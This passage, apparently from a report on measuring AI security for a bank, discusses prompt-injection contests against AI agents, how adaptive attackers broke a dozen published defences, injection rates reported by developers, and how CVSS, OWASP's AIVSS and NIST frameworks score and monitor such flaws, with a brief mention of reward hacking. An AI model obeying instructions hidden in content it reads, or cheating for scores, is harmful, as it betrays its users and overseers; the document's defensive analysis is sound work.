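
The rate per target is 30% if the 30 successes are spread over six tasks, but only 5% if they all came from one badly protected task. A thief usually needs only one success, so this rate is closer to what the bank fears, but it is meaningless without the number of attempts allowed.

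A public contest in 2025 shows how much these figures can differ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to attack agents built on 22 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The agents used simulated tools in 44 simulated settings. Participants tried to make them leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes.

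Over a month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate per session, which could include several messages, was 12.7%. But participants found successful attacks on every model for every kind of behaviour they targeted, so the rate was 100% when counted by model and kind of behaviour.

Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the conversation. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This difference is the most worrying result for the bank because its assistant reads material from outsiders all day.

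The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most did so on close to 100% with ten. These attacks had already succeeded against at least one model, so the results reflect what a well-equipped attacker could achieve, not an average one. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on the others.

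Those models are all now old. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a later contest with 13 models, 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing, which is closer to what happened in EchoLeak. Again, attacks succeeded against every model. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the full paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so the finding does not come only from outside critics. NIST, whose AI centre took part, considers such contests a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attackers.

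### How the number of attempts changes the answer

Say each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assistant that resists 99% of malicious emails will therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who sends a hundred, which costs almost nothing.

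The same arithmetic limits what the bank can conclude from a perfect result. Suppose the testers make 100 attempts and all of them fail. The true rate may still be above zero, and a common way to say how far above is to find the rate at which 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03*

If 100 attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. But if the rate were 3%, at least one of another 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

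The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, attacks on the model as a browser agent had a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is treated as one trial, this very good result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3%, in scenarios of the same kind. It sets no such limit for other kinds of scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its alignment tests, where "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

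Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attacks seldom are. An attacker who sees how the assistant responded to one email can write a better one. If the chance of success is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to about 95%. An attacker who has an email that works can also send it again, perhaps to other companies that use the same assistant.

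Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half of the bank's 20 tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each task the testers would expect to have broken about 43% of them, and more attempts could never raise that above half. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have behaved a little like this. At a constant 17.8% per attempt, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed within 50 tries. VentureBeat reports success rates after 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so some targets were evidently still unbroken.

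The bank therefore can't work out the rate per target from the rate per attempt. Its testers have to measure both, and should report the result after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined how much learning helps an attacker by testing 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

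Those low rates came mostly from weak tests. Developers had often used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let its attackers adapt to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate when attackers adapted |
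|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore instructions inside it | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

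Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, and MetaSecAlign let through a reported 2%. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought both defences were close to secure.

More than 500 human attackers did better still in an online contest against the defences, succeeding in every case the team evaluated. They collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, on which an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. A bank that tests its assistant only with an automated tool is therefore likely to underestimate the attack success rate.

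The team also found that automated judges were unreliable, because a model that grades attacks can itself be fooled. They therefore checked by hand that none of their successful attacks had merely exploited the scoring.

These rates don't predict how many criminal emails would get through, because the team tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard that was. In the tests on filters, the automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each try, which a thief writing to the bank would not. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than MELON. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They dispute the near-zero figures because a test that fails to break a defence cannot prove that no other attack will.

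### The laboratories' own figures

Developers now publish attack success rates for their models, and the newest rates are much lower than those of 2025. Anthropic tested prompt injection for the system card of Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a Gray Swan benchmark for instructions hidden in outside material:

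| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

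OpenAI reports robustness rather than attack success. In October it gave GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, the indirect attack success rate is 2.87%, which looks close to Opus 5's 2.0%. But the 2.0% is for 15 attempts. If the 2.87% is for one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is about 35%. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether the two models are nearly equal or far apart.

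Even if the attempt counts matched, the comparison would be doubtful because the laboratories use different tests. VentureBeat described how they differed for the spring 2026 models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with the benchmark that came out of the 2025 contest, an attack tool called Shade and 129 browser environments of its own. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report. Meta released open models and a set of security tools, but had no card for a closed model. A gap between two companies' figures could come from the models, but it could equally come from the agents' tools, the active safeguards or the attackers' skill.

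One way round this is for an outsider to run the same attacks on everybody's models. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that does so, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way 94.3% of the time. (Gray Swan is developing other benchmarks with Nvidia, which evidently didn't spare its model last place.)

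The tracker also covers the current flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for which iAfrica gives rates of 4.1% and 0.8%. These rates are for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score on a task, though they are easy to mistake for attack success rates. Reward hacking involves no attacker, so comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% with Gemini's 2.3% doesn't show that Astra resists prompt injection better than Gemini.

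A figure from the tracker still describes the model in Gray Swan's test agent. The bank's assistant has its own filters and permissions, so the bank would have to run its own tests of the model with those in place.

### A proof that some attack always exists

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, argues that no amount of testing and repair will bring the true attack success rate to zero. The argument builds on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In the version Vassilev uses, for any fixed checker there is a true statement that it can't prove. Vassilev applies this to guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system from doing forbidden things, and concludes that any finite set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompt. A developer can add a rule for that prompt, but the new set is also finite, so the theorem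 still applies.

The argument appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and in June NIST presented it as a reason to give up "one and done" security. Practitioners were already moving towards the same view. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists. It gives no method for finding one and no estimate of how long the search would take or how much damage would follow. Vassilev accepts this, and wants defenders to make the search require more resources than attackers have. In his programme, red teams constantly look for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

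The 2025 contest suggests that successful attacks were still far from prohibitively expensive. Its prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. That figure is a rough guide, not a market price, because participants also gave their time and many of the successes were probably repeats of one idea.

Even if every system can be broken, testing helps the bank choose between products and decide whether to accept updates. If attackers achieve 2% of their targets within 15 attempts against one assistant and 94% against another, the first is the better choice. For updates, suppose the testers run the same 1,000 attacks each time the supplier changes the model, and 12 succeed against the old version and 31 against the new one. If the two versions were equally robust, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, so the bank should hold back the update. With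 only 100 attacks, a rise from one success to three would be very weak evidence that the new version is less robust.

A ranking holds only for attackers like those in the test, though. Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign both looked excellent until the attackers adapted. A fixed set of attacks also wears out once developers have trained their models on it, which is why the organisers of the 2025 contest planned to keep their leaderboard private and refresh the attacks through new contests. The bank could use its fixed set to catch updates that make things worse, and hire new attackers from time to time to estimate how robust the assistant is now. (Some security specialists go further and argue that benchmarks cannot measure security at all.)

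### Damage from attacks that fail

An attack can do harm without achieving its aim. The bank's testers plant an instruction in each of its 500 past payment requests, of which the assistant normally handles 490 correctly. The assistant obeys the instruction in ten cases, so the attack success rate is 2%. In another 90 cases it detects something wrong and refuses to process the request, although the invoice is genuine. If it would have handled all 100 of these requests correctly without the attack, it now handles only 390 of the 500 correctly.

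The measure that picks this up is the loss of accuracy under attack:

*accuracy on untouched cases − accuracy on attacked cases*

The loss in accuracy here is 98% − 78%, or 20 percentage points. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to delay the bank's payments. The bank should also report the accuracy on untouched cases, because a supplier could make the loss look small by selling an assistant that refuses a lot of ordinary mail even without an attack.

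The harm from a successful attack also depends on what the assistant is able to do, which is the part of Vassilev's programme that doesn't rely on better guardrails. A simple estimate is

*average harm per attempt = attack success rate × harm per success*

If 2% of attempts to steal customer records succeed and each success exposes 5,000 records, the average is 100 records per attempt. A better filter that halves the attack success rate would reduce this average to 50. Limiting the assistant's account to opening 50 records per session would reduce it from 100 to 1.

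## Listing and scoring AI flaws: CVSS and OWASP's AI scoring system

A round of attack testing can find dozens of weaknesses when the bank has time to deal with only a few. For ordinary software, security teams use the CVE catalogue and CVSS severity scores to decide what to fix first. Patch cadence depends on both, because an unlisted flaw rarely produces a patch to count, and Britain's 14-day rule applies to any flaw that scores 7 or more.

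### How a flaw gets a number and a score

Whoever finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor. Some vendors, including Microsoft, can issue CVE numbers themselves. They reserve a number and later publish an entry that names the product and the type of weakness. For EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June, according to GCVE. No public list mentioned the flaw in the five months between Aim Security's report and the published entry.

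A CVSS score is calculated from a set of multiple-choice answers. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the eleven questions behind the base score in version 4.0. Five are about how hard the attack is: whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do anything. The other six are about damage to confidentiality, integrity (here, whether data stays correct) and availability, with three for the system with the flaw and three for other systems.

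Two scorers can answer differently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and NVD, the US government's catalogue, gave it 7.5. Both used version 3.1, which has slightly different questions. They agreed on how easy the attack was, which was worth 3.9 points. NVD judged that the attack exposed data and did no other damage, which was worth another 3.6, making 7.5. Microsoft judged that it also altered some data and reached beyond Copilot into other systems. That raised the damage to 4.7 points, and version 3.1 multiplies the total by 1.08 when an attack reaches another system:

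*(3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3*

Two answers therefore moved the flaw from High (7.0 to 8.9) to Critical (9.0 and above).

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw in an AI assistant gets the same base score at a firm where the assistant reads one shared mailbox as at a bank where it reads everything. Customers can adjust the score for their own safeguards and the system's importance, but they must do so separately for each flaw.

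A second Copilot flaw from 2025 has the same CVSS answers as EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3, but the two have very different forecasts under EPSS, a separate system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives about 0.5% for the second flaw, while GCVE's figure for EchoLeak in November 2026 was about 7%. The 7% is hard to take at face value because Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak on its own servers 17 months earlier, so attackers should have had nothing left to exploit.

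### AI flaws that fit the catalogue

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs, and the CVE catalogue handles them well. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a TrendAI report, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, which was 4.42% of all CVEs that year and 34.6% more than in 2024. The most common type was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Code injection came second. Web programmers have dealt with both for decades, and a patch usually fixes them.

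The count uses a broad definition of "AI-related". About half of the 6,086 entries since 2018 concern graphics chips and their software, such as Nvidia's drivers, which people also install to play games. The ranking of bug types is also uncertain, since only 664 entries recorded a type. In TrendAI's data, 2,829 entries, or 46%, had no CVSS score, so a bank that sorted its repairs by score would need another way to rank those entries.

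Attacks on the models themselves are harder to score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) rated 56 published attacks, including prompt injections, backdoors and model theft, under CVSS and three other systems. They found that scores varied little from attack to attack, and concluded that many of the scoring questions, especially the rigid ones in CVSS, don't suit such attacks. Their method may partly explain the small variation, because they averaged the answers of three language models, and averaging reduces differences.

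An AI model or agent can also produce harmful output while remaining technically secure, which leaves the usual CVSS questions with little to measure. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes the problem this creates for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws and set the payment by severity band.

### Why faults in a model resist patching

Two reports from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explain why these faults are hard to fix. *Securing AI* found that patches for trained models often fix only part of the vulnerability, and that they are expensive or make the model perform worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023) reports on a workshop of experts held in summer 2022. It adds that a fix may require retraining the model, may make it worse at handling legitimate inputs, and may not be feasible at all.

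The bank's toy fraud model shows how a repair can hurt honest customers. Suppose thieves learn that £3,000 payments from a new country get through, with a score of 0.62. The bank could raise the model's constant from −2.94 to −2.03, which lifts the score of those payments just over the blocking threshold of 0.8. But a regular customer's £6,000 payment at home, which used to score 0.69, now scores 0.84, and the bank blocks that too. Raising the weight for new countries instead would spare this customer, but the bank would then block every honest £3,000 payment from a new country, because the model gives these the same score as the thieves' payments.

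A weakness can also belong to a whole class of models. EchoLeak's CVE entry names one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft could close the route by which data left Copilot, but it couldn't stop language models in general from obeying text in their input. That broader weakness has no single product, version or vendor for a CVE entry to name. The second Copilot flaw was also a command injection that disclosed information. Its description is too short to show whether the attack worked in a similar way, but we would expect a series of such entries if each repair closes only one route.

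CSET compares such systems to old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, whose users have to do more to protect themselves. It expected responsibility to move from vendors to users for the same reason. EchoLeak was an exception, since only Microsoft could fix it. The prediction is a better fit for prompt injection in general, because the customer decides what an assistant may read and do.

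Weaknesses can also differ between copies of a model. Some companies retrain their models continuously or adapt them to each user, so an attack or fix that works on one copy may fail on another. If the bank retrains its fraud model every week, a tester's report from last month may describe a weakness that no longer exists or miss one that has since appeared.

Musser and colleagues also point out that people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone in sunglasses is harder for a facial recognition system to identify, but wearing them is not really an attack. The bank has a similar difficulty with the thief who buys groceries for three weeks before making one large purchase, because an honest customer might make any of those payments.

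Even so, the workshop's participants mostly wanted organisations to try extending their existing security processes rather than create a separate system for AI. They expected developers to leave some systems running with known weaknesses and to limit the harm instead.

### Disclosure since 2023

Disclosure practice has changed a little since then. Microsoft now lists cloud flaws such as EchoLeak, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment to EchoLeak's entry within three days. It recorded no known exploitation, judged that criminals could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total. Girnus and colleagues report that the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin first included an AI infrastructure category in 2025, which gives researchers a reason to look for and report such flaws.

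*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate AI catalogue whose entries would record the type of model and weakness, and the possible mitigations. That would suit flaws with no patch. But its example rates inadequate input filtering as "High to Critical", which wouldn't help the bank decide what to fix first.

Changes like these mainly help with products that many organisations use. The poisoned fraud model would still have no entry, because nobody outside the bank runs it.

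### OWASP's formula

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has developed a scoring system specifically for AI agents. It released version 0.8 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more dangerous. For example, a flaw in a passive reporting tool might let an attacker read a database. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

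The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP does not accept version 3.1 scores, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores can be used. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. For autonomy, the agent scores 0 if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems. For tools, it scores 0 for read-only access, 0.5 for a tightly limited mix of reading and writing, and 1 for broad, powerful access. For memory, it scores 0 if it has none, 0.5 if it remembers within one session, and 1 if it remembers across sessions.

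The score is

*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP sets 0.97 so close to 1 because an attacker can often reuse a demonstrated attack on an agent just by copying its text. CSET had found nearly the opposite, that demonstrated attacks on models were brittle and often failed. The two were probably considering different attacks, since CSET mentions varied lighting and noisy data, which hinder attempts to fool a camera, whereas a prompt injection is ordinary text.

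### Scoring the bank's assistant

Take the forged email that makes the assistant report a supplier's new account details as confirmed. The CVSS 4.0 answers might be:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The email comes from outside |
| Complexity | Low | The attacker writes one sentence |
| Special conditions | None | The assistant reads all incoming mail |
| Privileges | None | Anyone can write to the bank |
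| User interaction | Passive | The clerk only has to read the summary |
| Integrity of the assistant | High | Its summary contains false details |
| Integrity of other systems | High | The bank pays the wrong account |
| Confidentiality and availability | None | Nothing leaks or stops working |

Version 4.0 has no short sum like the one for EchoLeak, so scorers use a calculator. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, uses exactly these answers to score a similar attack at 8.3. The bank's flaw therefore rates High before scorers consider what kind of agent it is in.

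The ten factors come next:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | Staff approve every reply and payment |
| Tools | 0.5 | It reads mail and saves drafts |
| Natural language | 0.5 | It uses language to find and summarise, not to act |
| Context | 0.5 | It draws on a narrow set of information |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its answers vary within limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show what it read and wrote, but not why |
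| Memory | 1 | It keeps notes across sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | It has one fixed account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own settings |

The sum is 3.5. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, so the threat multiplier is 0.97, and the uplift is 1.7 × 0.35 × 0.97 ≈ 0.58. With no safeguards, the AIVSS score is 8.3 + 0.58, which rounds to 8.9 and is still rated High.

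Changing one input at a time shows what moves the number:

| Change | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | High |
| Natural language scores 1 instead of 0.5 | 9.0 | Critical |
| The assistant can pay invoices by itself (autonomy and tools both 1) | 9.1 | Critical |
| All ten factors are 0 | 8.3 | High |
| All ten factors are 1 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Partial safeguards | 7.4 | High |
| Strong safeguards | 5.9 | Medium |

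Letting the assistant pay invoices without a person checking adds only 0.2 to the score, even though it would alarm most security teams, because the CVSS score already takes up most of the scale. The judgement about safeguards affects the score far more. If clerks always confirm new account details by telephone and the assessor rates that safeguard as strong, the score drops by three points to 5.9. That is well below the CVSS score of 8.3, which OWASP describes as a floor. No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, even if its CVSS score is 10. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

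The factors account for most of the final score when the CVSS score is low. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant towards inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory in such cases instead of concentrating on a patch. But the formula also gives any unmitigated flaw with a demonstrated exploit, however trivial, a score of at least 7.3 if the agent's factors add up to 7.5.

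### How far to trust the number

The factors are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but no known distance between them. Full autonomy is more dangerous than partial autonomy, but nobody has established by how much. Adding the factors treats every half point as the same amount of danger. An agent that makes payments on its own with powerful tools gets two points for those abilities, the same as a chatbot gets for a long memory and erratic answers. OWASP tells users not to average finished scores for this reason, but its formula produces those scores by adding ordinal factors.

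Some abilities also count twice. When assessors rate damage to other systems under CVSS, OWASP tells them to consider everything an agent's tools can reach. The tools factor then raises the score again.

Two careful assessors could easily disagree about the bank's assistant. One might give memory 0 because this attack doesn't use it, which would lower the score to 8.7. The rubric suggests rating what the agent can do, but several of OWASP's worked examples give a factor 0 because it plays no part in the attack. Self-modification is just as unclear. The rubric gives a full point to an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or can generate or run code, but one worked example gives the full point to an agent that only retrieves information from a poisoned database. An assessor who followed that example could give the bank's assistant a full point for its saved notes, which would raise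 the flaw to Critical.

OWASP's document reports no test of whether assessors agree, and no data on whether higher-scoring flaws go on to cause more harm. Evidence from older systems is also limited. Microsoft's and NVD's scores for EchoLeak differed by 1.8 points. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their language models against official ratings of nine ordinary CVEs, the CVSS answers matched completely for seven, though the models may have seen the official ratings in training. Under SSVC, which produces a decision instead of a score, only one of the nine matched completely, partly because some of the official answers had gone out of date.

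In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its contributors about which risks were most severe. They ranked manipulating an agent's goals near the top and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, near the bottom. The worked examples reverse that order, with scores of 7.1 for goal manipulation and 9.4 for cascading failures. Each example covers a single scenario, so the mismatch doesn't refute the formula, but the survey can hardly count as the "external validation signal" that OWASP calls it, especially as the respondents had helped with the project.

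AIVSS scores also bunch together at the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples range from Low to Critical under CVSS, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. If the bank applied its 14-day rule to AIVSS scores of 7 or more, all ten would qualify, and the scores would do little to help it set priorities.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Version 0.5 took the average of the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, then applied the multipliers. With the same inputs, the bank's flaw would have scored

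*(8.3 + 3.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 5.7*

which is Medium. *Beyond the Mandate* still used version 0.5 in August, five months after version 0.8 came out.

The maintainers acknowledge much of this. They describe the system as a living framework, received more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and tell users to rely on the severity bands and treat the score as one input among many. Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, argues that the field needs a standard way to measure the risks of agents. Without one, each team ranks its findings by its own criteria, and nobody can compare results or learn which judgements were wrong. CVSS also produces disagreements, but organisations still find it useful.

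That argument is fairly strong within one organisation. If the same few people score all the bank's findings with the same version, many of their quirks will affect every score alike, and the ranking may still be useful. The argument is weaker for comparing suppliers, because each would choose its own assessors and could call its own safeguards strong. The bank should therefore ask suppliers for the separate answers as well as the total. If a supplier changed its assistant from drafting payments to making them, the total would rise only from 8.9 to 9.1, but the answer for autonomy would go from 0 to 1.

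## Adding AI to existing control frameworks: NIST's profile and Europe's legal requirement

A severity score helps the bank decide which known flaw to deal with first, but it does not make anyone responsible for looking after the fraud model over time. For ordinary systems, organisations assign that responsibility through control frameworks, which are published lists of safeguards. An organisation that adopts one usually keeps an inventory of its systems, names an owner for each control and has auditors check the evidence.

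The argument for extending these frameworks to AI is mostly practical. A bank that already lists its servers can add its models to the same list, and the people who review who may change the payment system can also review who may retrain the fraud model. A separate AI programme would need its own inventory, auditors and budget, and neither team might take responsibility for a badly protected server that runs a model. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that people in both cybersecurity and AI strongly favoured guidance based on NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

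### How NIST's profile works

The Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary. It lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For the fraud model, these functions might mean deciding how much risk the bank will accept, listing the model and its data, limiting who can change them, noticing tampering, containing it and restoring a clean version.

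The Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, goes through the 106 outcomes and adds notes about AI. NIST wrote it for organisations that already have a security programme and does not mean it to replace other frameworks. The notes cover three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts.
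- Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI.

The fraud model comes under Secure. The malware detector comes under both Secure and Defend, because it is an AI system the bank has to protect and also one of the bank's defences.

NIST rates the priority of each outcome in each area, giving 318 ratings. A 1 means high priority, a 2 moderate, and a 3 "foundational", which NIST stresses is not the same as low. Megas and colleagues call setting these priorities a "subjective exercise" based on experts' observations. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they note that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

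| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor systems and their data (DE.CM-09) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect stored data (PR.DS-01) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep logs (PR.PS-04) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep tested backups (PR.DS-11) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintain and update software (PR.PS-02) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Declare incidents (DE.AE-08) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

NIST's profile gives patching a priority of only 3 for securing AI systems, because the usual advice already covers it. It gives patching the higher priority of 1 for thwarting attackers, who may use AI to target unmaintained code. On this view, AI makes the bank's 97% patching figure more important.

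### From an entry to a measurement

Under outcome DE.CM-09, organisations monitor their hardware, software and data for signs of trouble. Megas and colleagues add that AI can create data and run its own code, so organisations need new ways to monitor its actions. They suggest watching inputs for attempts at manipulation and outputs for odd behaviour. For AI used in defence, they list warning signs such as unexpected file writes and newly generated programs. Under Thwart, they warn that attackers may use an organisation's own computing power.

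The entry has no formula, so the bank would have to choose one. The simplest is

*AI systems with monitored inputs and outputs ÷ AI systems in use × 100*

If the bank monitors the fraud model and the email assistant but not the malware detector, the share is 67%. Like antivirus coverage, this figure measures where monitoring is installed without testing whether it works. The bank could test the monitoring by planting events, but the entry does not require this.

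The entry on logs, PR.PS-04, is more specific and recommends recording settings such as detection thresholds. If a dishonest employee raised the fraud model's blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, a stolen-card payment that scored 0.85 would go through, even though nobody had changed the model or its file. The bank could count threshold changes made without an approved request, and it would need to explain any it found.

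PR.DS-01, on stored data, is less helpful. Megas and colleagues give it a 1 under Secure because poisoned data can damage a model, but they write that the remedies, encryption and backups, are the same as for other software. The bank would then measure the share of its training data that it encrypts and backs up. That share could have been 100% on the day the dishonest contractor delivered the false records, because the bank would have encrypted and backed up those records too.

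The entry also warns that models "will not train well" on tampered data, which is true of crude poisoning but not of a backdoor. The share of records with a documented source would be a more useful figure than the share that are encrypted.

For recovery, PR.DS-11 recommends tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. Another entry warns that earlier versions of a model may have the same weakness, which can make it hard to build a sound replacement.

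The low priority for declaring incidents seems a mistake. Under Secure, the draft gives it a priority of 3 and notes that standard practices apply, but those practices would probably have led the bank's staff to record 50 fraudulent payments as ordinary losses. However, a separate entry with a priority of 2 recommends criteria for triaging AI-related incidents, and NIST's planned revision of its incident guidance may supply those criteria.

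### The control overlays

The profile describes what an organisation should achieve. NIST is preparing overlays that give more detail on how to achieve it. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS to match the US government's new term for AI.

In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which includes models that score or forecast, such as the fraud model. NIST matches known attacks on AI to controls in its catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and then tailors the selection to a particular use. The outline covers predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants.

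NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, the middle of its three standard sets of security controls. The outline covers eleven sample controls. Five are in the baseline, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning, and six would be additions. NIST keeps the wording of all eleven requirements and explains how each applies to AI. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model.

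One of the five, SI-04(02), covers real-time monitoring. For AI, NIST extends it to all interactions with the training data and the deployed model, and expects automated tools to identify poisoning and evasion attempts. Existing scanners miss many backdoors, so the bank would need to know a tool's detection rate before relying on it.

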